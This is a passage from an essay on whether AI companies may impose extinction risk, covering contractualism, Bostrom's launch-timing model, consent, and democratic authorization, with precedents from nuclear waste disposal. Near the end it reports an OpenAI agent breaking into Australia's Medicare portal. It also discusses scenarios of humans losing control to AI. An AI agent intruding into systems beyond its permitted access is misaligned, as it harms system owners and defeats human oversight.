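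An AI executive would have a serious defence, even against people who had refused, if she could truthfully tell every living person that the project improved that person's prospects. The risk of extinction fits the ex ante test better than the vaccine does in one respect, because everyone would live or die together, rather than a thousand people dying while the rest benefited.

### Hostages, farmers and ambulances

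Rüger thinks Frick's argument proves too much. In one example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one weak and 25 made of extra-heavy glass. A bystander must choose whether to shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where the cracking glass will disfigure each hostage and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that he should save her by shooting at the others.

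If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage then has a 25 in 26 chance of surviving unharmed if the villain shoots at the weak box, which is worth about 9.62 to her. Shooting at the others is worth about 9.52 to her. Under the ex ante test, the bystander should therefore let someone die to spare the others a much smaller injury. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should change the answer. A defender of the test can reply that each hostage, thinking only of herself, would have chosen the same thing.

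Some people exposed to a risk have no expected benefit from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life but faces a small risk from debris falling from the aeroplanes that pass over his home. Contractualists can answer that Jeb benefits from a broader rule that lets people live as they choose, as he does by farming in his own way, as long as the risks to others are small. This is a good answer for aeroplanes, but it doesn't extend to a 10% chance of extinction, because that risk isn't small and it threatens Jeb's way of life as much as anyone's.

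A justification given in advance may also no longer hold once the danger becomes clear. Frances Kamm compares two policies for ambulances. One lets them speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. The other forbids a driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see if five patients on board would die if she did. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although the numbers are the same. Likewise, an AI company that was justified in starting a project might not be justified in releasing a system that had failed its safety tests.

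Other contractualists doubt that only prospects matter. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the ex ante test cannot explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices. Jussi Suikkanen would count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. On his approach, a serious risk of catastrophe would weigh against building AI even if the catastrophe never happened.

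### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

The most detailed argument that AI is worth the risk comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped draw attention to the danger of human extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery, whereas a healthy man who plays roulette risks a life he could otherwise expect to keep. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

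His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine brings everyone's risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and keeps it there. Life expectancy is then about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

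(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general formula. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life in each case. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to almost 99%. The length of life matters far more. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33%, or 67% if life were also twice as good.

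Few people value every extra year equally, as this model does. Bostrom points out that most people would refuse a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Later versions of the model use a figure from health economics to give each additional year less weight. With fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, this lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%, because the possible gain is so large.

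Bostrom's paper counts only people who are alive now, so the loss of all future generations adds nothing to the harm of extinction. It also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that people live in a simulation. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

When a critic took the model to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that this was a misreading. The model shows only that launching at that level of risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and it leaves out factors such as fairness between people.

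The critic was disturbed by a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a lottery that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy in the lottery is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than without it. Under the simple model, the lottery would therefore be preferable to no lottery, even though it would kill almost 7.8 billion people. If future generations matter at all, the lottery is also better than the 97% chance that everyone dies, because it leaves survivors.

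Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the results are the same. He also noted that a lottery leads to very unequal outcomes. His first point helps his opponents' case, because if it matters how people come to die, and not only how many are expected to, then it may also matter whether a company exposed them to the danger without their consent.

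### The young and the old

An average can rise while some people's prospects get worse, so the ex ante defence works only if each person gains in expectation on Bostrom's calculation. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life and a failed one kills everyone. If the probability of failure is x, a person with R years left gains when (1 − x)(R + 20) > R, or x < 20/(R + 20). The table gives the results for people aged about 20, in middle age and aged about 80.

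| Years left without AI | Gains if the risk is below | Change in expected years at 10% risk | At 25% risk | At 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | +12 | 0 | −20 |
| 40 | 33% | +14 | +5 | −10 |
| 9 | 69% | +17.1 | +12.8 | +5.5 |

At a 10% risk, which is near the lower end of the insiders' estimates, all three people gain. At 25%, the figure Amodei gave for things going really badly, the youngest breaks even. At 50%, the oldest gains five and a half years but the youngest loses 20, so the launch is not in the youngest person's interest.

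If success brings 1,400 years instead, even someone with 60 years left gains at any risk below about 96%. Whether everyone gains therefore depends as much on what medicine achieves as on how dangerous AI is, and both are unknown. It also depends on who gets the treatment, because a person who could not afford it would bear the full risk for no extra years, unless AI helped her in some other way.

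Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable should. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour moving even faster. Such a policy is a reasonable way for a government to settle this conflict, but it means giving up the claim that the risk is a good bet for everyone.

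### Waiting for better odds

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Frick's principle selects an option only if it is better for every person than every alternative, so launching now would have to be better for everyone than both waiting and never launching.

Bostrom models the delay too. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and declines at a continuous rate *r*, the launch date that maximises life expectancy is

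*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the result is negative, the best time is now. With the 40-year and 1,400-year lifespans, a starting risk of 50%, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time under this model is a little over nine years away. The chance of killing everyone would then still be about 19%.

Waiting 20 years instead would reduce the risk to about 6%, and the average person would keep 89% of the life expectancy that the recommended date offers. Someone who cares about humanity's survival as well as her own might gladly accept that trade. The delay would be worst for people who are close to death. In the model, about 39% of those now alive would die of other causes within 20 years, compared with about 21% by the recommended date.

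The best launch date differs for the young and the old even if success brings 1,400 years of life. Under the formula, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, a person with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, but a person with nine years left should want to launch immediately. No date is best for both, so Frick's principle does not determine when to launch.

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards systems capable of superintelligence and then, if necessary, pausing before deploying them. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In his more elaborate models, the best pause lasts a few months or a few years for many settings. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or less careful countries, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. But he thinks a much longer wait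 could make sense if doctors found effective treatments for ageing without superintelligence.

These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that an immediate launch would be better for everyone than a well-run delay. His advice to hurry first and pause later also depends on companies being willing to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing.

### Altman on accepting some harm

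In an October 2026 interview with Politico, Sam Altman made a more limited version of the argument. He said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that he would not give up those gains in return for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. But he excluded the gravest dangers, such as humans largely losing control of AI.

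Altman was therefore not defending a gamble like Bostrom's. A society can recover from hacks and scams, as it can from traffic accidents, but not from extinction. If Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board is even roughly right about the odds of a takeover, AI companies are exceeding the limit Altman set by creating the kind of risk he says nobody should accept. Altman can avoid that conclusion only by arguing that the risk is far lower, and he has declined to give a number.

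Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that "nobody elected Altman to make that choice". The objection would apply even if Altman were right that AI will do far more good than harm, because he could still lack the authority to accept the harm on other people's behalf.

### A patient who refuses

Bostrom's comparison with surgery is a problem for the view that consent is unnecessary, because surgeons need consent. A competent patient may refuse a heart bypass that would probably save his life, and a surgeon who operated anyway would wrong him even if the operation succeeded. The patient in Bostrom's example decides for himself whether to take the risk, whereas an AI company would be deciding for eight billion people, many of them healthy.

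One possible reply is that people cannot accept or refuse superintelligence individually, as patients can with surgery, because it would affect everyone. If all the patients in a ward shared a single blood supply, a surgeon would have to treat everyone or no one. Operating would endanger those who refused, while doing nothing would leave those who wanted the operation to die of their disease. Since either choice overrides someone's wishes, one refusal need not settle the matter, but this does not entitle the surgeon to decide without asking the ward.

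A defender of the project may say instead that people would agree to it if they thought clearly about the odds. Ronald Dworkin, in "The Original Position" (1973), argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, and on Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

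Contractualists can accept Dworkin's point, because they rely on people's reasons, not on an imaginary promise. The second vaccine is better for a child whether or not anyone imagines her choosing it. But adults also have reason to want control over the risks they face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which city officials must remove hazardous waste. They can warn the residents, knowing that some will ignore the warnings and injure their lungs, or remove the waste secretly, which will injure fewer people but give residents no chance to protect themselves. Contractualists favour the warnings, partly because secrecy fails to treat people as responsible adults. So even on their theory, the option with the least expected harm is not always the right one.

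David Enoch argues in "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017) that what a person would agree to can matter, depending on what her autonomy requires. Sometimes she needs the final say, which hypothetical consent cannot give her. At other times it matters more that her life fits her deepest commitments. For example, if an unconscious patient has always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, what she would have said is a good guide to treating her in keeping with her beliefs.

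Hypothetical consent to AI risk may have some place for people who cannot speak for themselves, but relying on it for competent adults denies them the final say. Any claim about what people would accept also has to start from their actual values, which others often misjudge. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people responsible for making decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value their lives, but it is also a reason for caution about choosing on other people's behalf.

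### What people care about besides their own lifespans

Olle Häggström thinks the model misrepresents what people want. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he imagines asking an average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that she would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. In his view, people want their children to live and the world to continue, and he himself cares about generations not yet born.

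Bostrom considers people's concern for others. A grandmother who would herself benefit from an early launch may prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man may want an earlier one for his parents' sake. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only people alive now. For a person who wants humanity to continue after her death, no number of extra years for her family would make up for what she loses in an extinction.

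Most people may care mainly about those already living, and a defender might cite falling birth rates, or how little governments spend on the distant future, as evidence. But caring more about one's own children than about posterity is very different from being indifferent to whether humanity survives. Neither man has measured these preferences, and surveys are better evidence than anyone's guess about the average person.

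A supporter of the model could also argue that people are confused, and that on reflection they would want what it recommends. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects imposing a 95% risk of killing everyone in exchange for a chance at very long lives.

His other complaint is that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. In the paper's defence, it is about which launch date would serve people's interests, and Bostrom says he is not recommending a policy. Häggström regards that disclaimer as a form of deniability and fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice anyway. Even if every number in the model were correct, the old and the young would still want different dates, and someone would have to choose. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he calls "a bit much", so he asks instead for the consent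 of a solid majority of the world's population.

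## The view that a democratic decision can authorize the risk

No company can ask eight billion people individually for consent, but those people or their representatives could decide together whether to accept a risk. Defenders of democratic authorization accept that giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project, but they deny that a company may therefore go ahead on its own judgment. In their view, a company wrongs the public by imposing a grave risk before the public has decided whether to accept it, even if the risk would have been worth taking.

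Häggström, who wants elections fought on AI risk, thinks the companies should let the public decide on their plans even if those plans cause no catastrophe, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and change the whole of society. That goes rather far, since cars and the internet also changed society and hardly anyone voted on whether to allow them. The case for a vote is much stronger when the technology might kill members of the public.

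### Calls for a public decision

The best-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures by 22 October 2025. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

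The early signatories included people from opposite ends of American politics and people outside it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Prince Harry. Russell and Bengio stressed different conditions. Russell called the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", while Bengio also wanted the public to have a much stronger say.

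Because both conditions must hold, the public could refuse a system that scientists agreed was safe, and public enthusiasm could not end the ban while scientists still had doubts. Companies may now build until a legislature stops them, but under the proposed ban nobody could build until the public agreed. The statement does not specify who counts as the public or how to measure its buy-in. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had asked. It had done so by commissioning a poll, which covered only Americans and did not amount to a decision.

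In November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic staff expected humanity to hand certain decisions to superintelligent AI, and thought that in some cases humanity should. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He thinks the case against autocracy applies equally to rule by AI (Open Magazine, *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*).

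The journalist Garrison Lovely answered him the same day in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Lovely (2026) argues that a democratic process for such an important technology would begin with whether to build it, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else. He asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who develops the first nuclear weapons and is merely open to the idea that governments should have a say in their use. Anthropic once consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles it gives its Claude models, but Lovely points out that the company decided what to do with their answers and never asked whether the models should exist.

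Lovely also compares Amodei's timetables for governance and for AI itself. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that he favoured some kind of joint governance by democratic countries, which would be "the work of years". Yet he has written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. On that schedule, companies would build the technology before governments were ready to oversee it.

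In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) attributes the delay to the slowness of legislatures, which he compares to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that because Congress can take years to act, Anthropic and other safety advocates have so far pushed mainly for measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws.

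Lovely's charge of inconsistency is partly right. Amodei was writing about whether AI should govern people, and someone can oppose that without thinking a company needs a vote before building a product. Democracies generally allow what they have not banned. But appealing to the slowness of legislatures is an argument from efficiency, and Amodei says efficiency should not override self-determination. If he puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%, his own principle counts against running the risk before lawmakers catch up. He could reply that his rivals would carry on without him, but that is an argument about consequences and gives Anthropic no authority to decide. Lovely also says no public would vote for the project. He may be right, but the case for holding a vote does not depend on the likely result.

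### Acting in the public's name

A vote to allow an AI system does not make the system safer, so if the vote can make a forbidden project permissible, it must do so some other way. Philosophers have studied this kind of authorization most closely in the case of war, where governments kill people and endanger their own citizens on the public's behalf.

In *Authorization and the Morality of War* (2016), Seth Lazar argues that authorization by the community affects whether the good a war does is enough to justify its harm. Fighting without authorization adds a wrong that the war's benefits must also outweigh. As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government at war uses the community's resources and name, and exposes it to danger. Authorization also gives the government reasons it would otherwise lack. For example, citizens have an interest in governing themselves, but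 a government that fights for this interest without their permission acts against it. A war authorized by a democracy might therefore be justified when an unauthorized war with the same casualties and prospects would not be.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose the benefits of a project fall slightly short of justifying its risks, and one benefit is a society in which people work much less. Unlike a company acting on its own initiative, a parliament that chose this society after a serious debate could claim to be serving people's interest in shaping their own future. Serving that interest might add enough benefit to justify the risks.

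On Lazar's account, authorization is one consideration among several. It would not justify a project whose expected harms far exceeded its benefits, and a project without it could still be permissible if the stakes were high enough. Lazar also requires that authorization come from someone who can act for the public, such as a parliament. An AI company does not gain that standing merely because parliament has not intervened. Even a proper vote may not be enough. According to *Public conception of political authority*, officials have legitimate authority when they act "in our name" and not merely "for us", so their rules must reflect the citizens' own perspective. An AI law that lobbyists wrote and legislators passed unread would be unlikely to meet that standard.

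### An equal say for people who disagree

Other philosophers justify democratic authority by the fairness of the procedure. Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that members of a political community should treat one another as equals in a way that all of them can see. When people disagree about justice, no policy will look fair to everyone, but they can all see that a vote gives each of them an equal say. Someone who loses a vote on AI knows that her judgment counted as much as anyone else's. If a chief executive decides alone, she has no say, however good his reasons.

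Christiano thinks voting is especially suitable when people have roughly equal stakes in the result. The risk of extinction comes close to meeting this condition because everyone would die, although the old and the sick have less to lose and may have more to gain from developing AI quickly.

David Estlund doubts that fairness is enough. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (Estlund, 2007), he describes a jailer ordered to hold a man for 20 years for embezzling $1,000, although the jailer can see that anything over five years is indefensible. Estlund thinks the jailer may and should hold him for the full term, because the sentence came from a responsible trial. He then replaces the trial with a vote in which citizens imprison whomever they want in prison, such as a business rival. Everyone, including the defendant, has one vote. This procedure is perfectly fair, but it gives the jailer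 no justification, because nobody has tried to find out who is guilty.

A vote on AI would likewise have to be an honest and competent attempt to judge whether the risk is justified. If it met that condition, the people who carried out the decision might be acting permissibly even if the voters were mistaken. Estlund lists conditions that would cast doubt on a decision to go to war, including restricted debate, official deception, public ignorance of the facts and excessive power for those most eager to fight. He allows that real politics contains some of each, so a procedure can fall short of the ideal and still have authority.

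Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, limits the argument to cases where the authority has considered all the significant evidence available to the person it commands. An engineer who had seen an alarming test result that never reached the legislature could not rely on the legislature's approval. Estlund also says that authority must lapse when the harm is severe enough, and his example is an order that would contribute to the imminent collapse of civilization. The soldier in this example knows the outcome rather than facing a risk of it, and Estlund gives no probability at which the duty to obey would end. But many AI insiders fear a harm of this size. So even on a view friendly to authority, a vote might authorize an engineer to help impose a very small risk of extinction but not a large one.

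Jonathan Parry reaches a similar view for a different reason. In *Authority and Harm*, he argues that a government has authority over people when they will act better by following its directions than by relying on themselves. In his example, citizens threatened by a volcano can save the most lives by digging a connected system of trenches to divert the lava. They need a common plan, so each should follow the government's even if it contains some mistakes. AI companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did are in a similar position, and a law binding them all would help. But this argument better supports obeying a government that tells the companies to stop than relying on one that tells them to proceed, because no company needs coordination to take a risk, and the companies usually know more about their models than the government does.

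Parry also denies that a valid order always obliges its victims to submit. Soldiers may be justified in following a mistaken order to annex a neighbour's territory, yet the neighbours may fight back. But he thinks a citizen arrested by mistake should not use force against the officer. An outvoted citizen is more like the arrested citizen, while someone in another country is more like the neighbours.

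### Votes as evidence

A vote might also be evidence that the risk is worth taking. The usual argument relies on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of people, *n*, vote on a question with a correct answer, and that each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

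where *k*, the number of correct votes, runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of three people is right about 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. If each voter has only a 45% chance, the effect reverses, and the majority of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that voters rarely meet these assumptions. People who take their opinions from the same few news programmes, or from the same chatbot, are not judging independently. Weaker versions of the theorem allow for some dependence between voters, but they could justify leaving the decision to a panel of experts just as well as to an electorate. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which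 is doubtful when people are voting on values.

The probability that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years does not depend on anyone's values, and there is little reason to think the average voter can estimate it when specialists differ so widely. How much risk is acceptable, however, does depend on people's values. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. People can be confused about their own Faust parameters, but specialists have no special insight into them. Specialists could therefore estimate the danger and leave the public to decide how much of it to accept.

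A good opinion survey would provide much the same evidence as a vote about what people will accept. If a vote has an authority that a survey lacks, that authority must come from the equal say a vote gives people or from their representatives' right to act for them.

### What a valid authorization would require

These theories suggest five conditions for a real authorization of AI risk. The first is that voters or their representatives answer a specific question, since nobody can act in the public's name without knowing what the public approved. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American voters showed in the 2026 midterm elections that they were "unhappy about AI". But an election that fills hundreds of offices does not show what chance of extinction they would accept. A usable question might be whether companies may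 train systems that can improve themselves without human supervision, and under what limit on the estimated risk.

The limit would have to cover the whole programme, not each model separately, because the risks accumulate, as Häggström warns. If each of 35 releases carried a 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving them all.

Voters would also need adequate information, because an uninformed vote is not a competent attempt to judge the risk. They would need to know the range of expert estimates, why experts disagree, and what the companies know about systems they have not released. The public could hardly authorize unreleased models it had not heard of. Castro cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, that employees have questioned whether some internal models could safely be released at all.

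A vote can authorize the risk only if voters can realistically refuse it. If the vote came after the companies had built the system and much of the economy depended on it, voters might have no practical way to reject it, even with "no" on the ballot. This is the strongest part of Lovely's complaint about consultations that let people adjust a product whose existence is already settled.

Everyone must have an equal say, and giving each person a vote is not enough to ensure this. A company that could outspend its opponents many times over, or whose chatbot was the main source of advice on how to vote, would have far more influence than other participants. Christiano holds that a society treats people as equals only if they have freedom of expression and a minimum of economic resources as well as a vote.

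Finally, the public must be able to change its mind. Representatives act in citizens' name only as long as citizens can dismiss them, and people honestly trying to answer a question need to be able to correct their mistakes. For AI, this requires the technical ability to stop as well as the legal right. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei thinks AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A legislature that waited until such a process was well under way might still have the legal right to revoke permission but be unable to stop it. Häggström adds that companies must run a model internally to test it, so a review just before public release comes after some of the danger has begun.

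### Burying nuclear waste

Some governments have already asked communities to accept long-term risk from a dangerous technology. Spent nuclear fuel stays hazardous for about 100,000 years, and countries that want to bury it have to do so near where people live.

In Sweden, the nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, asked municipalities for permission to study their land. Voters refused in referendums in Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and SKB left both places. In 2009 it chose to build its waste repository at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station. Swedish law gives a municipal council a veto, although the national government can override it in exceptional cases. A fund that the nuclear companies pay into helped Östhammar examine the plans independently. Its council voted for the repository by 38 to 7 in October 2020, and the government approved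 it in January 2022.

Finland's law gives the host municipality a veto that the government cannot override. The council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 in January 2000 to accept a repository on the island of Olkiluoto, and the Finnish parliament ratified the project by 159 to 3 in May 2001.

The United States took a different course. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare several possible sites, but in 1987 Congress ordered it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state's governor, Kenny Guinn, formally objected in April 2002. Congress overrode him by 306 to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate. Nevada kept fighting the project, the Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010, and no spent fuel has gone into the mountain. In 2012 a federal commission recommended seeking sites with the consent of the communities involved.

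An elected Congress approved Yucca Mountain under its own rules, so the project had a democratic authorization of a sort. But the members who voted for it mostly represented people who would be rid of the waste, while Nevadans would have to live near it. Christiano's point about stakes explains why this was wrong, since an equal say is a poor way to decide when the majority can give the danger to someone else. A national vote on extinction risk would be fairer in this respect, because the majority would be endangering itself too.

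The Nordic votes came close to meeting all five conditions. They concerned a particular facility, people had years to study it, and the refusals in Storuman and Malå had shown that a community could say no. There is some truth in the objection that SKB kept looking until it found a town whose jobs already depended on nuclear power, but it did at least respect the refusals and look elsewhere.

When Malå refused the repository, its residents were free of it and SKB could ask another town. An AI developer could not resolve a refusal this way, because a catastrophe caused by AI would reach everyone wherever the company worked. Sweden also had existing waste that it had to put somewhere, whereas refusing superintelligence, which does not exist yet, would leave nothing comparable to dispose of. Even in Sweden, a council representing some 22,000 people decided for thousands of generations, though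 later generations could dig up the canisters, at great expense, if they came to regret the decision.

### People who lose the vote or have none

If 52% of 200 million voters accepted the risk, they would impose it on the 96 million who voted against it. Conscription is a difficult case for critics who would say that no majority may endanger people's lives in this way, because many people think the United States was entitled to draft soldiers for the Second World War. About 16 million Americans served in that war, most of them as conscripts, and about 400,000, or one in 40, died.

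That is a much higher risk than governments accept from factories or medicines. But the country was defending itself against an enemy that already threatened it, and it exempted young children, the infirm and many conscientious objectors, whereas a vote to build superintelligence would exempt nobody. Conscription is a good precedent for accepting some AI risk to avert another danger of similar size, but a weak one for accepting it in the hope of better medicine or faster economic growth.

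Constitutions protect some rights from ordinary majorities. Christiano goes further and holds that a democratic decision has no authority when it knowingly violates the core of people's democratic or liberal rights. He gives the example of a law that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. The loss to her is small, but he thinks the law is void because a legislature's right to decide depends on giving every citizen an equal say.

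If a majority exceeds its authority by taking even two votes from one person, it seems hard to defend a majority that knowingly risks every future vote of every citizen. A defender of the majority can fairly reply that a disenfranchised citizen can see that the law treats her as inferior, whereas extinction would treat everyone alike, including the people who voted for the risk. Christiano's argument about equality therefore doesn't clearly forbid imposing the risk. He allows that other principles may also limit democratic authority, and a right to life is the obvious candidate. But few people think this right rules out every serious risk that a majority might impose, as conscription shows.

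Children make up more than a fifth of the American population but cannot vote, and their interests may differ from those of voters. If AI would either add 20 years to everyone's life or kill everyone, a child with 75 years left would gain life expectancy only if the chance of death were below about 21%. For someone with nine years left, the threshold would be about 69%. An ageing electorate could therefore approve a gamble that raised most voters' life expectancy but lowered their grandchildren's.

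Parents might vote with their children in mind, and in 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving them extra votes to cast on their children's behalf. But in medicine, there are limits on the risks parents can accept for a child. American research rules normally allow a child to take part in a study with substantial risks only if the likely benefit to the child justifies them. Applying the same principle to a vote on AI would require a much lower limit on the risk than the average adult might choose for herself.

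Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong people who are not yet born, since it would prevent them from existing. The case is simpler if humans survive but permanently lose control, because future people would then live under a system they had never accepted and could not change. Present voters might accept that danger for themselves, but no theory of consent or representation explains how they could accept it for people who would have no chance to reject it.

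### Decisions that nobody can reverse

The most serious objection to relying on a majority concerns what happens after the vote. It can be set out as follows.

1. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result partly because they may be able to reverse it later.
2. They can reverse it only if they are alive and their community still controls its own affairs.
3. Extinction or a permanent loss of human control would make a reversal impossible.
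4. So people who lose a vote on running such a risk lack part of the usual reason to accept the result, and the likelier the catastrophe is, the more they lack it.
5. A majority large enough for ordinary laws may therefore be too small for this one.

Democracies make some decisions that they cannot undo. In 1957 the British parliament let the city of Liverpool build a reservoir over the Welsh village of Capel Celyn, although almost every Welsh member opposed it. The villagers lost their homes for good, but they and their supporters could still organise, and their anger strengthened the campaign for Welsh self-government. Extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake. The argument therefore concerns the loss of a community's means of correcting its mistakes, and not only the permanence of a loss.

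A supporter of AI can reply that refusing also does irreversible harm. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could have saved a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean about six million preventable deaths, and those people could never vote again either. A patient with a fatal disease might fairly ask why the permanence of her death should count for less than that of a catastrophe that may never happen.

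It shouldn't count for less, and an honest campaign for a ban would have to tell her so. But a community that refuses a technology can still reconsider. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars in 1900, and its voters kept the ban through a series of referendums before lifting it in 1925. The delay did harm, perhaps including harm to patients whom a doctor with a car would have reached in time. Yet the voters could see how cars worked elsewhere and change their minds. They could not have reversed a decision to accept a technology that killed everyone in the canton.

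This difference is a reason to make approval harder than refusal, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority. The United States requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states to amend its constitution. Such a rule favours whatever happens if the vote fails, so it protects people from AI risk only if development stops without approval, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes. If development continued by default, requiring a two-thirds vote to stop it would let a minority keep it going.

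A higher threshold would also give healthy people more power to make sick people wait. Fixing a date for the next vote would reduce that unfairness, since a ban could not become permanent just because nobody reviewed it. The next vote could be held soon, perhaps after two years, and the law could let researchers keep working on narrower medical systems in the meantime. Some patients would still die waiting for treatments that the ban had delayed.

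## Whether one country can authorize a risk to everyone

Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, with about 77 million votes. Those voters are less than 1% of the roughly 8.2 billion people a global catastrophe could kill. Requiring a larger majority would barely change that share, because even if every American, children included, voted to let companies build superintelligence, about 96% of the people at risk would have had no say.

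Americans who lose a vote had an equal say in it and can usually try again, but a nurse in Lagos has no vote in American elections. This already matters for smaller harms. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The company learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Australia can regulate what software does on its own territory, but Australians do not elect the legislators who decide how a Californian company may test its models.

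In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, the South African columnist Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity, though he admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". Political philosophers have spent more time on who should get to vote, which they call the boundary problem. A democracy cannot settle this by voting, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote.

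### Everyone whom a decision affects

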